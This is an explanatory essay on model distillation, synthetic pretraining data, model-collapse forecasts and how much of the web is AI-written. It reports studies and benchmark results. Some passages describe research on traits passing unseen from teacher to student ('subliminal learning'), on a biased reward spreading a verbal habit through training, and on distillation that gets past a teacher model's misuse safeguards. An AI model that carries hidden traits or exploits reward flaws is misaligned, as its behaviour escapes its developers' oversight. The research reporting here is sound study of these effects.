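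Collapse theory describes errors that build up over generations of training, which cannot happen in a single step of distillation. A distilled student starts with what it learned in its own pretraining and learns once from a model that is usually stronger. It may miss some of the teacher's rare knowledge and still improve a great deal. The theory would apply if each student became the next teacher and nobody checked the outputs or added anything.

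### Early imitations of ChatGPT

The first careful test was discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

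The student models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge easily missed the factual errors in the answers.

A narrower experiment in the same study went better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on a test called Natural Questions, and trained on those instead:

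| Training | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, and that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would require a better starting model or an enormous, more varied dataset.

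### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried distillation with better starting models and far more data. It first trained a very large model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. R1, a successor with more readable output, scored 79.8%.

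To make the training data, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed any that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Together, the roughly 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each and total 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest set of ChatGPT answers in the earlier study.

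DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained another model, of the same size and family as one of the six, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table also includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems.

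| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
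| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

On every test, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. It still led on AIME, by 83.3% to 60.0%, when each model's most common answer out of 64 was used. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model finds by itself, while R1's traces contain many that a smaller model would rarely or never find.

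The comparison leaves out the resources needed to train the teacher. DeepSeek had to train R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning before anyone could distil it. DeepSeek also overstates the performance of its smallest student model by calling it superior to the best closed models. The student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored 79.2% on AIME.

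These results don't really contradict the study of ChatGPT imitations. R1's traces are concentrated in the fields the tests cover, so the experiment resembles a much larger version of the successful one with targeted questions. The starting models were also stronger, the examples were longer, and DeepSeek had checked the answers. Because all of this changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

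### Later methods and disputes

A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as training in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback on it. The feedback can cover every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole solution. Alibaba reported in 2025 that, for its open-weight Qwen3 models, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.0% for training on the teacher's own texts, and needed about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning.

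Some developers avoid distillation on principle. In its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It accepts that distillation is faster but considers the resulting model less robust and harder to steer, which would matter to developers who want to keep improving the model by reinforcement learning.

The leading American companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers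 against a set of criteria, so Claude supplied a reward for reinforcement learning as well as text to imitate.

By September, the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it says used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It attributes another 23 million to Moonshot in the same period. According to the report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers for training.

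OpenAI's position on Moonshot hardened over the same months. In July, the company's president would not confirm that Moonshot's latest model was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Earlier that month, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce had called such American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

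The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried but doesn't measure how much its models improved. DeepSeek's own student models needed only 800,000 examples, so 151 million exchanges could plausibly make a large difference. But a developer might discard most of them. Anthropic also has an interest in attributing its competitors' progress to Claude, because it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. It reports that its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges, but it gives no figures.

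### Whether distillation can raise the maximum

One objection is that distillation only spreads ability that some model already has. Gudibande and colleagues describe imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by their targets. Consistent with this, the best of DeepSeek's published student models scored seven points below R1 on AIME. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper says that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

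Even if every student were worse than its teacher, distillation could still help raise the maximum, because students are cheaper to run. Suppose a teacher solves an open problem in 1% of attempts. A laboratory that can afford 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one solution. With a student that succeeds half as often but costs a tenth as much to run, the laboratory can afford 1,000 attempts, and its chance rises to 99%. If a verifier can recognise the solution, the laboratory can train its next large model on it.

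Students can also beat their teachers directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones. The students consistently did better than the models that had taught them. To measure by how much, the researchers used

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

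If a weak teacher scores 60%, a strong student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the two other scores. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after learning from a model at GPT-2's level, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded confident predictions even when they contradicted the teacher. Students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

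The usual explanation is that the strong student beats its teacher by using ability it already gained in pretraining, while the teacher's labels mainly specify the task. Mistakes in the labels that look random can have little effect on the student, though it may still learn those that follow a pattern. The measure compares the student's performance with that of the same model trained on correct labels.

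In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that distillation beats ordinary training if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of computing power that grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, a model does as well learning from the original data. If developers would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is generally better.

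The strangest gains come from models that learn from their own unchecked answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. The researchers, also at Apple, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained each model on the rest without testing any of the code. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench:

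| Model | One attempt, before and after | Five attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |

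This seems to contradict the result that a model gains nothing from imitating itself, but that result assumes that the training text follows the model's own probabilities. Here the researchers altered those probabilities by changing the temperature and cutting off the least probable tokens at each step. The sampling settings therefore selected among tokens, even though nobody selected among finished answers.

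Zhang and colleagues explain why this helps with code. At some points in a program, which they call locks, only one token is right, but the model still gives many wrong ones a little probability. At others, called forks, several continuations could lead to different working solutions. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the opposite. Training on the altered samples removes more of the improbable tokens at locks while preserving variety at forks. Small changes at locks add up over a long program. If a program has 1,000 locks and the model chooses the right token 99.9% of the time at each, it gets them all right 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it does so 90% of the time.

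Adjusting the temperature of the original model didn't produce the same improvement. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from 41.3% to 43.5% across the temperatures tested, and the trained version scored almost 12 points higher than the best of these. In a separate search over training settings, the best run that cut off improbable tokens beat every run that changed only the temperature.

The model probably didn't learn to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve at all. The researchers measured at most five attempts, and they interpret the gains as ability that ordinary sampling had left unused. The experiment covers only one round. Cutting off improbable tokens in every generation would keep shrinking the tail, and low-temperature sampling made the replacement loop of Gerstgrasser and colleagues far worse. Many rounds of self-distillation might therefore ruin a model even though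 a single round can improve it.

### Traits that come with the outputs

A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models.

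Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case where both models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount Δ. On any text, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. In the direction of the teacher's change, this is

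Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear. It also depends on the shared starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect between models with different ones. A Chinese model distilled from Claude would therefore be unlikely to inherit traits in this way.

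The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, the risk may be smaller with full fine-tuning. The explanation is harder to test on OpenAI's models, where the effect was reliable, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Whether safety behaviour passes from teacher to student depends on what that behaviour consists of. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained wrote less toxic text as they learned from more ChatGPT answers, since ChatGPT's politeness was visible in those answers. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over, and that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. Both can be true because a student can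 copy a polite refusal if its training data contain one, but it cannot copy a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the teacher.

A verbal habit in ChatGPT shows how a trait can spread when a company reuses its own models' outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

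The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more frequent, some of those answers became fine-tuning data, and training on them made the words more frequent again. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

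This loop differs from the one in the collapse theorems because a slightly biased reward, rather than chance, spread the words. Similarly, a verifier that always accepts one kind of bad answer makes it more common with every round. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the reinforcement learning. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

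## Model-written text in pretraining data

OpenAI's goblins spread through fine-tuning data, which a company mostly assembles itself. Pretraining data is far larger. Developers add some model-written text to it on purpose, using prompts and filters they choose, and pick up some by accident because web crawls now include many pages that people wrote with AI. The pollution claim is about the accidental text, but most of the controlled experiments are about text added on purpose.

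### Textbooks and rewrites

One way to make training text deliberately is to have a model write new documents, usually in the style of a textbook. Microsoft's phi models made this popular. Phi-1 (2023), a small model trained partly on model-written textbooks and exercises, did surprisingly well on programming tests. According to *BeyondWeb*, the early phi models had under 2 billion parameters and beat models up to ten times larger. By phi-4 (2024), according to Kang and colleagues' summary, Microsoft argued mainly that such text improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text adds little. Microsoft also acknowledged that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make the model more likely to invent facts.

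The generator needs a different starting point for each document, or it will keep writing the same few documents. Kang and colleagues drew keywords from Common Crawl pages, turned them into outlines, and varied the intended audience. The keywords determine the topic, but the facts come from what the generator learned in training.

The other recipe is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing human document. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how NVIDIA did this with 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to mid-2024:

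1. Several classifiers score each document for quality, and the highest score counts.
2. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrites the low-quality documents in the style of Wikipedia. It does the same for high-quality ones, and also turns them into condensed passages, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Long documents go in piece by piece, because the model drops details when it has to rewrite a long text at once.
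3. Software deletes unfinished or very short outputs and strips openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".

The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals.

### What rephrasing preserves

In the collapse loop, a model decides both what to write about and how to write it. A rephrasing model decides mostly how. If P(x) is the distribution of human documents and q(y | x) is the probability that the model turns document x into text y, then the synthetic text follows

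Q(y) = Σ P(x) × q(y | x)

where the sum runs over all human documents. The topics and most of the facts still come from P, so a rare fact can get into the synthetic text even if the generator has never learned it.

A fact that occurs in only one document has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round of the counting loop described earlier. If a rephrasing model preserves 95% of the facts in its source documents, that chance is 5%. If developers also keep the original document, the fact can't disappear. The losses compound only if each round rephrases the previous round's output, in which case about 60% of the facts would be left after ten rounds. If every round rephrases the human originals, 95% are left.

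Rephrasing a corpus with a model can keep nearly all of its information and still make its style much more uniform. Su and colleagues, for example, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and cut off the least probable tokens, and both settings remove unusual phrasing.

Textbook-style generation is closer to the collapse loop, since a fact the generator has lost cannot appear in its output. One testable consequence is that textbook-style text should do worse than rephrased text when it replaces human text.

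### Controlled comparisons

Kang and colleagues tested model-written pretraining data at Meta by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, and the researchers measured how well each trained model predicted human-written text from curated collections.

Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most settings. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and rose as the runs grew.

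According to the paper's discussion, textbook-style text often made models worse even when most of the data was natural. In the scaling runs, however, a mix with one-third textbook text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, and only the mix with two-thirds stayed behind.

These results look inconsistent with the theory that any fixed share of synthetic data keeps the error above some minimum. When Kang and colleagues fitted scaling curves, the minimum error was lower for nearly every dataset with synthetic text than for web text alone. These minimums are uncertain because the fits extrapolate a long way from small models. The theory also assumes that the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data, which wasn't the case here. The web text was unfiltered, and cleaner text can make up for some loss of variety.

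*BeyondWeb* comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its main experiment trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 60% of them ordinary web text and 40% synthetic. These are the average scores on 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web text only | 56.6% |
| With web pages rewritten as questions and answers | 58.4% |
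| With Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbook-style text | 58.6% |
| With NVIDIA's rephrased text | 61.1% |
| With DatologyAI's rephrased text | 63.7% |

After 23 billion tokens, the last model matched the web-only model's final score. Part of the advantage comes from selection, because DatologyAI rephrased only good pages, while the web-only model was trained on a lightly filtered crawl. Textbook-style text also looks better here than in the Meta study, probably because these tests consist of questions, while the Meta study measured how well models predict human prose.

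Smaller experiments with 1-billion-parameter models separate some of these effects. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens of selected web text plus another 10 billion tokens that varied:

| Second half of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| A model's summaries of the web text, or Cosmopedia | about 47% |
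| Rewritten low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewritten copies of the selected web text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rewriting text that was already in the training set helped more than adding new human text. The rewriting model had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge from that training, which would be a form of distillation. The format of the rewritten text probably helped too, since less than 3% of web text is conversational and the tests consist of questions. *BeyondWeb* reports that adding more natural conversation gave only modest gains that soon levelled off, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

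Developers can also rephrase training texts instead of repeating them. Moonshot trained its trillion-parameter model *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that Moonshot rewrote knowledge-rich texts up to twice in different styles, so that Kimi K2 trained on the same facts in different words. The rewriting model processed long texts one segment at a time, with its rewrite of the previous segment as context. The method improved results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

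### Where the gains stop

Adding more synthetic text does not always help, and neither does using a stronger generator. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training data than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better overall and produced worse Wikipedia-style rewrites. *BeyondWeb* also reports little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters and finds that a generator's quality does not predict the quality of its text. Using smaller generators makes it cheaper to rewrite trillions of tokens.

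Larger models seem to benefit less from a high share of synthetic text. When Kang and colleagues increased model size and held the data fixed, a two-thirds share of rephrased text became slightly worse than a one-third share. A larger model can learn more from messy web text, so it loses more when developers remove some of it.

The clearest reversal is in Su and colleagues' experiments, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers suspect that the rewrites introduced misinformation, though the rewrites may also have dropped some facts. A 1.1-point difference in one run can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out chance. When the researchers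 replaced four of eight repetitions of the high-quality pages with synthetic versions, the average rose from 55.8 to 56.7 and MMLU didn't fall.

### A corpus that is nearly half synthetic

Few developers of large models say how much synthetic text they use in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) is a recent exception. It describes a family of open models, unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so close to half of it would be synthetic. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens with a different mix.

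Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions to problems, and most of the synthetic text was included without being checked for correctness. The K2 team argues that the model learns from each token separately, so a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, all of which a strict filter would discard. The team removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops and texts that break off.

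The argument treats mistakes as random noise, although models' mistakes often follow patterns. But after pretraining, the team trained its largest model by reinforcement learning with verifiers, which can correct some of the habits a model learns from unchecked text.

The K2 team worried more about repetitiveness than about errors. It reported that synthetic data at this scale easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns. To counter this, the team combined independent features of each prompt, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone, and based some of the writing on documents from an index of 994 million web pages. It then checked the text by compressing it with its own software, since repetitive text compresses better. The final synthetic text compressed about as well as natural text, which suggests that its wording wasn't unusually repetitive, but this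 test can't detect whether rare facts are missing.

After pretraining and a further stage on curated data, the largest model scored 92.5% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, the best result in the team's comparison with four other open-weight models. It scored 89.5% on MMLU, the lowest of the five, while the best model scored 92.8%. This fits the view that synthetic text helps reasoning more than knowledge, although the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to synthetic text. The project does show that trillions of unchecked synthetic tokens needn't ruin a large model.

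The team also found that the best data mix for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. A mix with more mathematics and exercises was best for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the team predicted from its scaling laws that it would be the worst of three mixes at 32 billion. The team chose a mix with more web text, although the expected gap was only about two points.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model from the Korean company SKT that was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the report, its developers generated new synthetic data with stronger open models as well as their own. The next generation of a model family may therefore learn from several other families, whereas most collapse experiments use a loop with a single model.

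### How much of the web is AI text

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. This second figure is less certain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these aren't a random subset. A separate study of Internet Archive pages, cited in Pew Research Center's methodology, also found a figure of 35% for newly published websites.

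Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, got a higher figure from the same archive. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, left out pages with very little text, and corrected for detection errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025:

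| Type of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu and .gov sites | about 6% |
| The most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| The least widely linked sites | 27.5% |

For English pages, the estimate is more than three times Pew's. To see how much of this gap detection errors could explain, suppose a detector flags a share F of all pages. If it catches a share h of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

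true share = (F − f) / (h − f)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were written by humans. Visokay and colleagues found that the same detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Correcting for both error rates raises Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, the detector would have to miss over 70% of AI-written pages at Pew's setting.

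That is possible, because the two groups set the detector differently. Visokay and colleagues used a more sensitive threshold, which probably catches more lightly edited text. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so their model has to subtract many false alarms. Between a tenth and a third of English pages probably contain AI text, depending partly on how much editing counts.

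### How well detectors work

Both groups used Open Pangram, a small language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples. It measures how unlikely a text is under one language model, relative to how unlikely another model's predictions for the same text are under the first model. This ratio tends to be low for AI text.

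The detectors Open Pangram and Binoculars caught fully AI-written English text about equally often. On essays that people had written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text and Binoculars 15%. False alarm rates also varied widely, and Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of website templates.

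Commercial detectors can do much better. Pangram 4, from the same company, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English AI text. Pew found that Open Pangram and another commercial version agreed on 96% of pages, but two unrelated detectors would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written. The two models also come from the same developer, so they may miss the same texts.

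Word lists are less reliable still, since models' writing patterns change. In Pew's data on pages published after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of words such as "delve" and "tapestry" had more than doubled by early 2024 and has changed little since. Em dashes were no more common in 2024 than in early 2023, but their frequency had more than doubled by 2026.

A developer can estimate how much AI text a dataset contains without classifying each page correctly. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections on three statistics: the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how closely several small language models' estimates of the text's predictability match. It compares these with the same statistics for text from before AI writing was common. In small tests, the score ranked collections by their degree of contamination, even when the AI text came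 from a held-out family of models.

The share of AI text in a training set can differ from its share on the web. Developers can lower it by keeping older crawls and favouring widely linked sites, which have less AI text. But quality filters may raise it. Su and colleagues trained two of their classifiers on language models' ratings of how educational a page is, and fluent AI text might score well.

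### Evidence of harm

A clean test of whether AI text on the web harms models would be to train identical models on crawls from before and after 2022, with the same filters and amount of text. Otherwise, improved methods can hide any damage. The evidence on average quality is less direct, and it doesn't point to a large loss.

In the *BeyondWeb* experiment with continuations, a model extended web pages in their own style, and nobody selected the results. These continuations resemble careless AI text on the web more than rephrased pages do. A model trained on data that was half continuations scored as well as one trained on human text alone. Myakala and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data in a small fine-tuning test. They warn that removing suspicious text can do harm if developers also remove human text.

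NVIDIA's data are a weaker hint. The web crawls in its dataset run to mid-2024, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7% of .com pages contained AI text in February and March of that year. An 8-billion-parameter model that got nearly half of its 15 trillion training tokens from this dataset scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's model of the same size. But most of the crawls predate ChatGPT, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI text the crawls picked up by accident.

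The evidence for a loss of variety is better, though again it comes mostly from deliberately generated synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of words in their synthetic data than in web text. Words missing from or rare in a training set, including some Danish and Turkish ones, caused some of the highest losses in testing. No single dataset covered them all, which may be one reason mixtures did best. *BeyondWeb* reports that varying how text is rewritten matters more in training runs of a trillion tokens, because a model stops benefiting from text that always has the same form.

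The number of different models that write the web's AI text could also matter. In Hodel and West's loops, several models learning from one another declined less over time than a single model did. This remained true when the researchers replaced a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round. Varying the models helped more than adding original text or changing the sampling temperature. The researchers' models were tiny and the measure was average perplexity, so the result is weak evidence about rare facts on the real web.

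Rare knowledge may be most at risk on little-known sites. The least widely linked sites belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and much of what they contain appears nowhere else. Visokay and colleagues attribute nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text to the two least-linked groups of sites. However, both web studies count edited text as AI text. If a roofing contractor gives a chatbot the firm's prices and asks it to write the page, the facts still come from a person, and this is closer to rephrasing than to blind sampling. A chatbot asked for a page about roofing without being given any facts can only repeat what it learned in training.

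Older crawls preserve facts that people wrote down before 2022, but not newer ones, such as who runs a local charity this year. For newer facts, it matters how much information people give the model and how often it gets the details wrong. Detectors and counts of AI-written pages don't measure either.

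## How predictions drawn from model collapse have fared

The web had almost no AI text in 2022, and now between a tenth and a third of English pages contain some. Companies have released several generations of models since then, so many of the early forecasts can be checked.

### Warnings about polluted training data

The first press warnings came within weeks of the preprint that named model collapse. In June 2023, The Atlantic's *AI Is an Existential Threat to Itself* quoted the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared training chatbots on ChatGPT's output to making photocopies of photocopies. A month later, the journalist Rahul Rao interviewed several researchers for Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*. In August, Bresge (2023) described the problem for the University of Toronto, where one of the preprint's authors works, in *Training AI on machine-generated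 text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*.

Deepa Seetharaman reported on the data shortage in an April 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which Nieman Lab (2024) excerpted. Freethink published *“Model collapse” threatens to kill progress on generative AIs* the same year. Snoswell (2024), in *What is ‘model collapse’?*, thought such forecasts were exaggerated.

| Date | Who | Wording | By December 2026 |
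|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Rao, in Scientific American | AI text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes 'poisonous'" | Not supported |
| July 2023 | Rik Sarkar, in the same article | "I believe it will become a consideration in a few years" | Right |
| July 2023 | Ilia Shumailov, in the same article | "the future is the models becoming more biased" | Unresolved |
| August 2023 | Bresge | Chatbots' output "may eventually drown out" human data online | Not yet |
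| April 2024 | Seetharaman, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues | Training on AI text is "the computer-science version of inbreeding" | A comparison that fits only unselected text |
| July 2024 | Shumailov and colleagues, in *Nature* | "it may become increasingly difficult to train newer versions of LLMs" without old web data or direct human data | Not tested, since developers still have both |
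| 2024 | Freethink | Collapse "threatens to kill progress" | Wrong so far |
| August 2024 | Snoswell | Catastrophic collapse "might be overstated" | Right so far |
| March 2025 | Schaeffer and colleagues | The best-known scenarios "can be avoided through standard ongoing practices" | Right so far for average performance |

Models kept getting better, which is evidence against Freethink's headline. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

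Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, have risen similarly. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it reached 94% by September 2026.

The 2026 part of that rise may be smaller than it looks. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised all scores. If every error had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a score of 40.7% on the old version would mean about 70% on the problems without errors. Even so, the corrections can't explain most of a rise from 2% to 94%.

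These scores refute the forecast that pollution would soon make new models worse than old ones, but they can't show whether pollution held the new models back. If better methods would have cut a model's error rate from 40% to 20%, and AI text in the crawl added three percentage points, the company would report a drop from 40% to 23%. Outsiders couldn't tell from that result that the rate would have been 20% without the AI text.

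Averages also can't show whether Shumailov's forecast about bias was right, because it concerns people and subjects that appear rarely in the data. Schaeffer and colleagues rejected most of the alarm about model collapse but considered the threat of losing rare data real.

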